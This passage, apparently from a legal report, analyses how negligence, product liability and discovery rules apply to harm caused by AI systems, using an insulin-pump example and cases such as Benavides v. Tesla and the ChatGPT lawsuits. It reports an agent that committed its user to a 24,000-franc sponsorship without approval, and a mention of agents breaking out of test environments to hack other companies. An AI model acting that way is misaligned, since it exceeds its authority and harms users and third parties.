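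If 10,000 pumps each query the model four times a day and the error rate is 0.3%, the model makes about 43,800 unit errors a year. Suppose one error in 1,000 puts a patient in hospital, at an average cost of $100,000 including the patient's suffering. The expected harm is then about $4.4 million a year. If the developer could prevent 90% of that harm by spending $300,000 a year on separate software to recalculate each dose, it would be negligent not to do so.

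Retraining the model for $2 million a year might prevent all the errors, and it would be worth the money if nothing else worked. But once the recalculation is in place, retraining can prevent at most another $440,000 of harm, so reasonable care would not require it.

The internal note could change this result. If it let engineers weaken the faulty feature for $50,000 a year and prevent half of the remaining harm, the developer would be spending $50,000 to avoid $220,000 in harm. Interpretability research can thus make a developer negligent for leaving in place a flaw that would otherwise have been too expensive to fix. The claimant would still have to show that the repair would have worked without making the model worse at other things.

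It is harder to argue that the developer was negligent for doing no interpretability research at all. Ordinary testing was enough to find the unit errors. A flaw that appears in one dialogue in ten million would cause about 1.5 errors a year in the same pumps. Even if each error caused a $100,000 injury, a $500,000 search for that flaw alone would cost more than three years of those injuries. The search would look more reasonable if it could also find other flaws, or if the model served a million pumps.

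Real figures are never this precise, and judges usually tell American juries only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula shows which records matter. The evaluation gives the error rate, complaints and logs suggest how many errors hurt someone, and budgets and engineers' messages show what a precaution would have cost.

### Connecting the carelessness to the overdose

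The patient must also prove that the overdose would not have happened if the developer had taken care. The difficulty depends on which precaution the patient says was missing. If the patient says the developer should have recalculated each dose, the patient only has to show that the recalculation would have caught a tenfold error, and nobody has to explain why the model made it.

If the patient instead blames careless training, such as the use of medical records with mislabelled units, it is much harder to prove that the carelessness caused the error. The model might have confused the units even with perfect data. Researchers could train a second model without the bad records and compare the two, which may be very expensive, or try to trace the error to what the model learned from those records. A claimant would therefore do better to argue that a safeguard was missing.

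| What the claimant must prove | Most useful internal evidence | What a mechanistic explanation could add |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Usually none for physical injury; for financial loss, perhaps tests for deception | Little |
| Foreseeability | Evaluations, incident reports and messages from before the accident | Proof of knowledge, if staff already had the explanation |
| Lack of reasonable care | Budgets, design documents, change records and tests of possible fixes | Evidence that a cheap repair was possible |
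| The carelessness led to the output | Comparisons of the model with and without the missing precaution | An account of how a training mistake produced the error |
| The output led to the injury | Logs | Almost nothing |

The date of the evidence also matters. An explanation that researchers produce for the trial may reveal what happened inside the model, but it does not show that anyone at the company could have known it before the accident. An engineer's earlier email saying "it keeps mixing up the units" has much less scientific value, but it would probably hurt the developer more with a jury because it shows that an employee had noticed the problem.

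### A reasonable alternative design

American claimants often add a product liability claim for defective design. Under the test in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. Courts in some states instead or also ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect.

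The alternative-design test resembles the Hand formula, since both weigh the benefit of a safer option against its burden. The alternative could be a different set of weights, but it could also be a dose limit, a clarifying question when a reading has no unit, or an earlier version of the model that made fewer errors. The developer's comparisons between versions may show that it had already built and tested the safer design.

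A mechanistic explanation would help the patient only if the patient's expert could turn it into a working alternative. The expert might weaken the unit-confusing feature and repeat the evaluation. A drop in errors from 3 in 1,000 to none would be promising, but 1,000 dialogues are too few to rule out luck. The developer would also ask whether the altered model had become worse at calculating doses in general.

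### Reaching a jury without explaining the error

Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a jury may infer negligence from the nature of some accidents. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle broke in a waitress's hand, and California's Supreme Court upheld the verdict in her favour even though she could not identify what the bottler had done wrong.

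Under older versions of res ipsa loquitur, courts ask whether the defendant had exclusive control of what caused the injury. This test fits AI poorly because, in a medical case for example, the developer may control the model while another company controls the instructions and the patient controls the settings. Ramakrishnan adds that control is weak evidence of whether the developer was careless. Under a newer version, courts ask whether such accidents ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

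Whether res ipsa loquitur, which lets a court infer negligence from the accident itself, applies to an AI model's mistake depends partly on how often careful developers' models make the same mistake. If careless developers' models confuse insulin units in 3 of every 1,000 doses and careful developers' models do so in one of every million, the error is 3,000 times as likely with a careless developer. If careful developers' models make the error once in 1,000 doses, it is only three times as likely with a careless developer, and the accident proves little by itself. Evaluations of competing models could therefore determine whether the doctrine applies.

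Product liability law has a similar rule, the malfunction doctrine. In many states, a clear malfunction can be enough circumstantial evidence of a defect for the case to reach the jury. Ramakrishnan wants courts to bring this doctrine into negligence law for foundation models (general-purpose models). If a model clearly malfunctioned, the jury could then find the developer careless even without expert testimony or other evidence of carelessness.

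Ramakrishnan suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. The tenfold insulin dose fits only the second, because confusing units is a mistake rather than a crime.

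The proposal responds to the problem that a claimant may have all the developer's files and still find no expert willing to interpret them in court. Many independent testers used to work at the leading laboratories and may own shares in them, and they depend on the laboratories for access to models. Academics also have reasons to stay on good terms with the industry.

Even with the doctrine, the patient would have to prove that the model caused the overdose, and would need logs to do so if the pump could have been responsible. The jury could reject the inference, and in this respect the proposal is weaker than the Directive's mandatory presumption for obvious malfunctions. The developer could also answer the inference with records of careful testing. The proposal would do little for someone harmed by a subtle error.

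Ramakrishnan also calls for regulation that applies before anyone is hurt, because he thinks negligence law would be insufficient even with better doctrine. A developer that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay the damages, so the threat of them gives it too little reason to prevent one.

### Two proposals for using operational records

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes inferring human fault from how an AI system operates. It uses the system's pursuit of goals, its predictions and its safety features as proxies for intent, foresight and the standard of care, respectively. A graph then connects the system to its developer, the company that deployed it and its user, to help a court divide responsibility. In one example, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale.

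Courts could readily use the part about safety features, because whether the pump system had a dose limit is an ordinary factual question. The proxy for foresight is more problematic. If the log records that the model wrote "this dose may be dangerous" before giving the dose, that might show that a safeguard could have detected the danger, but it would not prove that the developer's staff foresaw the overdose. Intent is not an element of negligence. The graph could help an expert explain a complicated case to a jury, but someone would still have to prove each connection in it.

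Yao's proposal is easier to apply, because it starts from the log of what the user and the agent did. Yao rejects both the user's state of mind and the model's internal representations as a basis for liability, writing that interpretability "cannot bear the evidentiary weight that tort adjudication demands". Instead, a court would examine the harmful step and ask four questions:

- Did a person give the agent an overall goal?
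- Does a chain of recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking for confirmation?

Yao discusses a case reported by the *New York Times*. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had never approved it. Yao concludes that the developer or another company behind the agent may be liable if the system had no spending limit or confirmation step. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority may share the fault, according to Yao.

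Yao also proposes a standard of care for agents. They should ask before taking high-risk actions, reveal their uncertainty and sources, check periodically that they are still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. If the logs are missing, the court could hold this against whoever controlled the logging, so that a company can't benefit from recording too little.

The four questions are useful but incomplete when applied to the insulin pump. The patient wanted stable blood sugar, the dose was a means of achieving it, and the agent had permission to set doses. An insulin injection cannot be undone, so the last question points to a missing confirmation step. Asking before every dose would defeat the purpose of an automatic pump, but asking before a tenfold dose would be reasonable. The questions cannot be used to determine whether the developer was careless about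 the unit errors themselves. They work best when an agent exceeds its authority, as in Davos, and less well when it does an authorized task badly.

A court could use the questions without accepting all of Yao's legal analogies. Yao compares an agent that abandons the user's goal to an employee who leaves work on private business, when the employer is not liable for the employee's acts. This is a good reason not to blame the user, but to hold the developer strictly liable, a court would also have to treat the software as a product and find its design defective. Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against judicial outcomes, and that users may get into the habit of approving every request.

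### Discovery in American courts

An American claimant can usually obtain much more internal evidence than a European one. Once a complaint plausibly alleges negligence, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allow discovery of any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. State courts have their own rules, many of them similar. The parties can demand documents, send each other written questions and examine employees under oath before trial.

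Because the patient has to prove fault, even a manager's emails about a rushed release are relevant. The patient can also subpoena documents from a company that is not a defendant, so a patient who sues only the pump's maker could request the model developer's logs and internal note.

Proportionality depends on the importance of the issues, the amount at stake, each side's resources and access to information, and whether the benefit of the evidence justifies its cost. If a claim is worth $300,000 and reviewing all of the developer's messages would cost $1 million, a judge might limit the search to the team that worked on medical uses. The fact that only the developer has the information weighs in favour of disclosure.

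A protective order can restrict who sees trade secrets. It may let the patient's lawyers and outside experts, but not the patient, examine a document, or require experts to inspect source code on a computer without an internet connection. A judge could impose similar conditions on access to model weights.

The federal rules also let a party "inspect, copy, test, or sample" electronically stored information. An American claimant therefore has a better argument for replaying a model than a European claimant, because Article 9 of the Directive refers only to disclosing evidence. But the committee that drafted the American rule warned that it creates no routine right of direct access to another party's computer system. An expert who wants to run the exact model version on the logged inputs should therefore explain why the existing records are not enough. Open-ended interpretability research would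 be harder to justify, since it could take months and might find nothing.

### Fault claims under national law in Europe

A European claimant must still rely on national fault rules to claim for damage to business property, or to sue someone who is not liable as a manufacturer or seller, such as a hospital that ignored an AI system's instructions. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the EU has not harmonized these claims, so they generally depend on each country's tort law.

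Who needs the developer's files can depend on who must prove fault. In Germany, the claimant normally has to prove it, but the Federal Court of Justice made an exception for manufacturers in 1968, after a contaminated vaccine killed thousands of a farmer's chickens. If the claimant proves that a defect from the manufacturer's side caused the damage, the manufacturer must prove that it was not at fault. An AI developer subject to this rule would need its test records and design documents to defend itself. A claimant who sues a careless user of AI may still have to prove fault.

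### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault claims easier to prove but left the definition of fault mainly to national law. In the text that the Council of the EU published, Article 3 would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. Unlike Article 9 of the product liability rules, it would have covered people who had not yet sued, if they had asked for the evidence and been refused. Courts could also have ordered disclosure from some companies that were not defendants, and ordered the preservation of evidence.

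If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the evidence was meant to prove. A hospital that withheld records of how it supervised an AI system, for example, would have had to prove that it supervised the system properly. Under the product liability rules, the court instead presumes that the product was defective, which does not help a claimant who has to prove fault.

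Under Article 4, the court would have presumed that the defendant's breach of duty influenced the AI's output if this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to show that the output caused the damage, and either prove the breach or have the court presume it. The duty also had to be one meant to prevent that kind of damage. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

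This presumption would have spared claimants from proving the part of a fault claim for which a mechanistic explanation is most useful. If the pump's maker had carelessly trained its agent on records with mislabelled units, the patient would not have had to explain how those records led the agent to give a tenfold dose. For high-risk systems, however, the presumption would not have applied if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link. For other systems, it would have applied only if proving the link was excessively difficult.

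The proposal had other large gaps. A claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system could rely only on breaches of certain duties in the AI Act, which included those on data quality and accuracy but not the duty to keep logs. The disclosure rules also covered only providers and users of high-risk systems, so they probably would not have applied to the developer of a general-purpose model that someone else built into a pump. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a page on the proposal's history, reports that a 2024 study by the Parliament's research service recommended covering general-purpose systems too.

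The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, seeing "no foreseeable agreement", according to ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive*. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led the Parliament's work on the directive, warned of a "Wild West" approach to AI liability, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. The Parliament's consumer protection committee disagreed, calling the directive premature and unnecessary.

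The formal withdrawal followed in October 2025. In December the Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*. A study that the Parliament published in July had recommended going further than the withdrawn proposal, with a dedicated strict liability regime under which a claimant would not have to prove fault, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*.

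### The dispute over new liability laws

The question returned to the Parliament on 22 October 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called withdrawing the proposal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted AI companies to be held responsible for harm in the same way as the maker of a phone charger that explodes. She also wanted the law to cover AI testing and development.

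The Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules. Kokalari also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules, but that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments had been very reluctant. He added that the AI Act and the revised product liability rules already cover some aspects of liability. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Act was enough to address the risks of autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

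The AI Act is a weak answer to the demand for compensation. Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the act, told Tech Policy Press that its fines can punish companies without compensating victims. Síkela's reference to product liability is a stronger answer, because those rules help many injured people more than the withdrawn proposal would have. But they don't help a company hacked by a developer's AI agent during a test. That company has to rely on national law.

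Reviving the 2022 text would solve only part of that company's problem. The company might benefit from the presumption of a causal link, but it could use the disclosure rules only if the agent counted as a high-risk system. A law that covered testing, as van Sparrentak wants, would need broader rules on access to evidence.

The US Congress is also considering AI liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push for civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models. The three frontier AI bills compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) would instead leave stronger state laws in place. One of them, the draft SAFE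 AI Act, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

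## What courts have asked to see in AI cases so far

In lawsuits over AI and older automated systems, the important evidence has mostly been logs, company documents and counts of a system's errors. Some judges have ordered access to a system's code or formula, but those systems were far simpler than a large language model. Several of the best-known AI injury cases have not reached trial, so most public information about them comes from unproven allegations in plaintiffs' complaints.

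### How companies resist requests for evidence

The study by Cen and colleagues is the broadest survey of these disputes. They started from cases they already knew, a casebook on law and algorithms, and news reports. They then followed citations from case to case and used AI research tools to find orders on access to evidence, which are often deep in a lawsuit's files. Their table has 13 entries, some covering several lawsuits. For each entry, they recorded what evidence one side requested, what it obtained, and which of ten recurring issues came up.

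On three of the issues, a company may argue that the other side doesn't need the evidence because a general description of its methods is enough, its own experts have already shown the system to be reliable, or a person rather than the system made the decision. Five more concern the burden on the company: trade secrets, users' privacy, cost, the form of access, and whether the company had to keep the records. The last two are difficulties for the person seeking evidence. The same outputs may have several possible explanations, and an outsider may be unable to test the system on the people it affects.

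Together, these arguments can leave a claimant unable to get access, because the claimant has to show why it is necessary and the company holds the facts that would show this. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof". They found that many cases ended or settled before trial, and that settlements often followed when court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws.

The study cannot show how often courts refuse access in general, because its authors chose prominent cases and cases they had connections to. It is better evidence of which arguments companies use and which have worked.

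### The crash data in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He bent to look for it, drove through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and her family and Angulo sued Tesla.

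The plaintiffs in a wrongful death suit against Tesla wanted the data the car had recorded about the crash. Tesla said the data could not be found, rather than objecting on grounds of secrecy or cost. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that the car's control units came from the Florida Highway Patrol in 2024. Tesla suggested switching them on to see what was left, but greentheonly, a hacker advising the plaintiffs, objected.

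The hacker worked from a copy of the Autopilot unit's contents. According to a Washington Post report excerpted in FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* (2025), he found the key data within minutes, although the system had marked it for deletion. He also found confirmation that Tesla had received a snapshot of the collision moments after it happened.

In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash and awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 and said the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), which includes the business group's July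 brief asking the court to throw out the verdict.

Nobody can say how much the recovered data contributed to the verdict, because juries do not give reasons. The data was a log from the accident itself, so it was relevant to what the car had done, and it allowed the plaintiffs to argue that Tesla had held the evidence all along. According to The Spokesman-Review, Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told reporters they had turned down "a lot of money" in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how Tesla had deceived them. Tesla declined to comment.

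Most people injured by a language model could not recover evidence this way. The car had its own copy of the data, and the police had its parts. If an insulin pump consults a model on the developer's servers, the pump's memory may contain the dose it received, but the full log of what the model read and wrote is on the developer's computers.

### Chat histories and safety flags in the ChatGPT cases

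In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide, alleges that ChatGPT coached him. Both sides rely on his chat history, which is the main evidence. OpenAI (2025) said it had submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, and that by December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

OpenAI argues that the teenager's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a November 2025 filing that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he first used it. No court has ruled on these arguments.

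The log can establish what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much weaker evidence of how the replies affected a person who already had other risk factors. Even an exact mechanistic explanation of why the model produced each reply would not help a jury decide whether the replies led to the death. The count of 100 referrals is also limited as evidence, because it does not show what the other replies said.

In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy granted a petition to coordinate *Raine* with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI. The company supported the petition and the Raine family opposed it. His order of 3 February 2026 paused all 12 cases and barred new discovery motions until a judge took over the joint proceeding, but the parties still had to negotiate over evidence they had already requested. The order did not decide which internal records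 OpenAI must disclose.

Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* confirms that the coordinated cases will go ahead in San Francisco. The organization, which represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI on 16 October (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

In the petition, the plaintiffs' lawyers blame design choices such as persistent memory, humanlike mannerisms and a tendency to flatter users. They expect discovery to involve terabytes of data and many depositions (interviews under oath), and argue that one round of it could serve eight cases about the same product. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of those eight are wrongful death claims and warns that the petition is partisan. If the lawyers pursue these claims about design, records of why OpenAI chose the features and how it tested them will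 matter at least as much as the chats.

In a separate case in San Francisco, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT helped a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, she claims that in August 2025 an automated check at OpenAI flagged the man under the heading "Mass Casualty Weapons" and shut down his account. The next day, she alleges, a member of the safety team reviewed the account and decided the suspension was a mistake, although the logs contained the names of people he was targeting.

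*Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), an urgent request filed in April, asked for a restraining order and faster discovery. If Doe can prove the allegations that an employee saw the warning flag and reviewed the chats before the later harm, they would be strong evidence of fault. She would not need to know why the chatbot answered as it did.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal case in Florida, shows how much courts can decide without internal evidence. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, took his own life following conversations with a Character.AI companion chatbot. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) reports that the judge decided in May 2025 to treat the chatbot as a product. The judge was ruling on whether the claims could go ahead, and did not find that the product was defective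 or had caused the death. The ruling matters for evidence indirectly, because once a product claim survives, the plaintiff can ask for records of how the company designed and tested the product.

### Twenty million chat logs in the *New York Times* case

The most far-reaching order on AI logs comes from a copyright dispute. The New York Times and other newspapers allege that OpenAI and Microsoft trained models on their articles without permission, and that ChatGPT reproduces parts of them. The newspapers asked for the training data and for logs of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI objected, citing commercial secrecy, technical burden and users' privacy.

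The first dispute was over whether OpenAI had to preserve its output logs. According to Cen and colleagues, the newspapers learned in November 2024, almost a year after suing, that OpenAI had not been preserving them. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles pretrial disputes in the case, ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's objection in June. The parties later agreed to end this general duty on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving those connected with websites the newspapers named.

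The law firm Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) treats the orders as a warning about how broad such demands can become, but also as a chance for companies to propose narrower methods that protect privacy. OpenAI did something like this when it proposed producing a sample of 20 million anonymized logs, though it then wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works.

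In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT user logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), OpenAI had not explained how its users' privacy was at risk when a protective order already restricted who could see the logs. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) reports that Judge Stein affirmed the order on 5 January 2026.

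Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) gives a good reason not to let a company search its own logs and deliver only the results. The other side cannot check whether such a search was complete or use the data to test a different theory. If OpenAI searched only for exact quotations, for example, the newspapers would not know how many close paraphrases it had missed.

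According to the same article, OpenAI retained "tens of billions" of logs. If the total was 20 billion, the sample covers one in every 1,000. The sample is still large enough to study rare behaviour. If ChatGPT reproduced a newspaper passage in one conversation per million, a random sample of this size would contain about 20 examples.

In the insulin-pump case, a similar sample could show how often the model confuses units in real use, though medical conversations can identify someone even without a name.

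The dispute over training data shows a risk of examining a model on the developer's computers. OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on two virtual machines, which the court called a sandbox. After the lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, the programs and search results on one machine disappeared. The newspapers blamed OpenAI's engineers, while OpenAI blamed improper handling of the sandbox. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to trace their articles.

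The two sides eventually agreed on a search for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. This method can miss paraphrases and articles that other websites republished. An expert running experiments on a model's internals in a similar sandbox would face the same risk of losing weeks of work, so a court that orders such access should require backups that the expert controls.

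The logs have not yet led to a ruling on whether OpenAI infringed copyright. *OpenAI faces possible expanded ChatGPT log production as US discovery closes* (Whitford, 2026) reports that in February 2026, shortly before discovery was due to close, a judge ordered the company to clarify quickly what was in another repository of conversations that the plaintiffs said existed.

### Counting wrong decisions in Michigan

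Between October 2013 and August 2015, a system called MiDAS decided without human involvement whether people in Michigan had committed unemployment benefit fraud. Someone who didn't answer an online questionnaire within ten days could face a penalty of up to four times the benefits they had received, and the system could start taking money from their wages. The state's Auditor General later reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud determinations and found no fraud in 93% of them.

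Cen and colleagues describe the long dispute over evidence in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a lawsuit against the contractors behind MiDAS. The plaintiffs wanted the rules that MiDAS followed and a record of every change to its decision trees, including who made it and why. The contractors claimed trade secrets. The state agency cited the confidentiality of benefit claims and estimated that checking the contractors' emails for legally privileged material would cost $1.5 million.

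The court rejected these objections and ordered the agency to produce claimants' files and a list of about 44,000 affected people. After eight months of non-compliance, when the agency had volunteered only 11 emails, the court ordered it to produce database files, decision-tree records and emails. At one point the agency proposed to print the database screen by screen and scan the pages, while lawyers for the defendants argued that a single query could export the same data. The court did not decide whether it could, but refused to let the agency use its control of the database to make disclosure as burdensome as possible.

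One of the defendants, the contractor Fast Enterprises, obtained the order against the agency in August 2019. A company accused of causing harm may therefore also need a court's help to get evidence, as a model developer would if only the pump's maker had the decisive log.

Some evidence could not be produced even under a court order. The mailboxes of several contractor employees had been deleted, in some cases after the agency had been instructed to preserve evidence. The plaintiffs also lost their expert on algorithmic accountability, because they had named him as a rebuttal witness and the court found that his testimony belonged in their main case. The contractors settled in 2023 for $180,000, shared among four plaintiffs, which was less than an eighth of the agency's estimate of the cost of reviewing emails.

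The most influential evidence was the Auditor General's error rate, which a federal appeals court relied on in 2019 when it considered whether the system had violated people's right to a fair procedure. Nobody had to explain which rule had produced each wrong finding, because the question was how likely the procedure was to punish innocent people. A court deciding which contractor had been careless would have needed the records of who changed the decision trees and why.

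### Documents, code and test results

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients claim that UnitedHealth used a system called nH Predict to cut off their care after hospital stays, although their policies promised that medical staff would decide. UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict is only a guide. The plaintiffs allege that managers set targets to keep nursing-home stays within 1% of the length the system predicted, and punished employees who deviated.

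UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the nH Predict system had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The judge refused in September 2025, partly because the plaintiffs might then have to go through discovery twice. The plaintiffs won access to documents about how the system works, why the company developed it and whether it meant the system to replace doctors' judgment. They did not get the system's data, rules, source code or medical guidelines.

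That division suits the claim, because if managers punished employees for departing from the predictions, then the system effectively made the decisions, and an email setting the targets would be better evidence of that than the source code. The code might have been more useful if the patients had claimed that nH Predict miscalculated stays.

*Mobley v. Workday* shows that a plaintiff can get a lawsuit started with evidence of outcomes alone. Derek Mobley claims that Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 the court held that the speed and pattern of the rejections made it plausible that software had screened him out based on protected characteristics.

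Plaintiffs have found it harder to get test results. Workday said no evaluation data existed for its matching tool because the tool was "an algorithm, not a model". The court accepted this, even though the plaintiffs pointed to a Workday fact sheet describing statistical tests for bias in the same tool. Accepting that distinction seems mistaken, because whether a company tested its software does not depend on what the software is called. Workday also claimed legal privilege for its internal audits. It said applicant data belonged to the employers, but subpoenaed employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday.

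In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case brought by authors, the issue was whether Meta had searched its own files properly. A Meta witness testified that the company had found no evidence of what it had downloaded from a pirate library, but Meta later produced a former employee's download logs. The authors discovered an internal database of approvals for training data only because another document linked to it. By then, the judge had ruled for Meta on fair use, a defence to copyright infringement, and suggested that cases with better evidence of market harm would often end differently.

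The court also refused to order Meta to produce the raw data behind some of its training sets. It found that this would be disproportionate because Meta had called the data "massive" in a technical paper. Cen and colleagues object that Meta was explaining why it preferred a smaller, better dataset, not how hard it would be to hand over the larger one. A judge facing a similar claim about model weights or logs could ask for the actual size of the files and how long it would take to copy them.

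### When courts have looked inside a system

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, people with developmental disabilities in Idaho challenged a tool that had cut their care budgets. The state had to produce the tool's training data, its formula and the inputs and outputs for each person. The formula was a statistical model that multiplied each variable by a fixed weight and added the results to a constant. Anyone with the weights could calculate how much each answer on a form changed a person's budget.

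The Idaho case came closest of these to giving a court a full account of how a model computes its result. Disclosing the formula's weights explained the tool because each weight belonged to a named variable. A language model has billions of weights with no such labels, so a court would not necessarily learn as much from them. Researchers would still have to work out how the model uses them to compute its result.

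Reading a program's source code may not help without the data needed to check its results. In Houston, teachers challenged software that rated them by their students' test scores. Their expert saw part of the source code under a protective order but could not reproduce any teacher's score, because the software calculated all scores together and compared them with a statewide average. The court found that the teachers had no meaningful way to check their ratings and allowed part of their case to continue. The school district settled by agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores that nobody could verify.

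The strongest argument for examining a program's internals comes from criminal cases about TrueAllele, which estimates how likely it is that a mixed sample contains a suspect's DNA. Defendants wanted the source code so they could check it for errors. The developer objected, citing trade secrets and its published validation studies. Cen and colleagues identified 24 proceedings with disputes over access to the code, and courts refused to order disclosure in 21 of them.

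In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered disclosure. It noted that the developer or law enforcement had conducted 35 of the 36 validation studies, and that none of the studies covered the version at issue. It also considered FST, a comparable program. An independent review of FST's source code had found that the program silently left some of the genetic data out of its calculation, an error that no validation study had revealed.

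All three courts that granted access had heard specific arguments about errors in similar software that only an independent review had uncovered. This suggests that a claimant seeking access to a model's weights should probably cite a published example in which researchers examined a comparable model and found a dangerous flaw that ordinary tests had missed, which would be more persuasive than general statements about opacity. The analogy has limits, because a programmer can read source code line by line but cannot read weights that way, and a criminal defendant has more at stake than most people suing for damages.

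### Have courts used mechanistic explanations?

None of the 13 entries in the table by Cen and colleagues lists a mechanistic explanation of a neural network as evidence that someone requested or obtained. The cases below, some of which are not in that table, depended on other kinds of evidence.

| Case | Central internal evidence | What the evidence has done so far | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
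| *Benavides* | Crash data from the car | Formed part of the dispute that led to a verdict for the plaintiffs | Appeal pending |
| *Raine* | Chat history | Supports competing accounts of the death | Coordinated with other cases, no trial yet |
| *New York Times* | Output logs and training data | No ruling on infringement yet | Discovery closing in February 2026 |
| *Cahoo* | Files, emails and decision-tree records | A state audit's error rate mattered more to the appeals court | Settled |
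| *Lokken* | Documents on the system's purpose and use | No ruling yet on who made the decisions | Claims for breach of contract continuing |
| *Mobley* | Evaluations and applicant data | Timing of rejections got the claim past its first hurdle | In discovery |
| *Kadrey* | Training data and download logs | Some records emerged after Meta had won on fair use | One claim continuing in March 2026 |
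| *K.W.* | Formula, training data and individual results | Helped show that the budget tool was deficient | Court ordered a new design and regular tests |

These cases give little evidence of whether a judge would reject a mechanistic explanation, because there is no sign that anyone offered one. Many of the systems were simple enough to understand from their code or rules. In other cases, the legal question was about outcomes or people's conduct. A survey of court files could also miss some explanations of this kind, because expert reports may stay sealed or remain unseen after a settlement.

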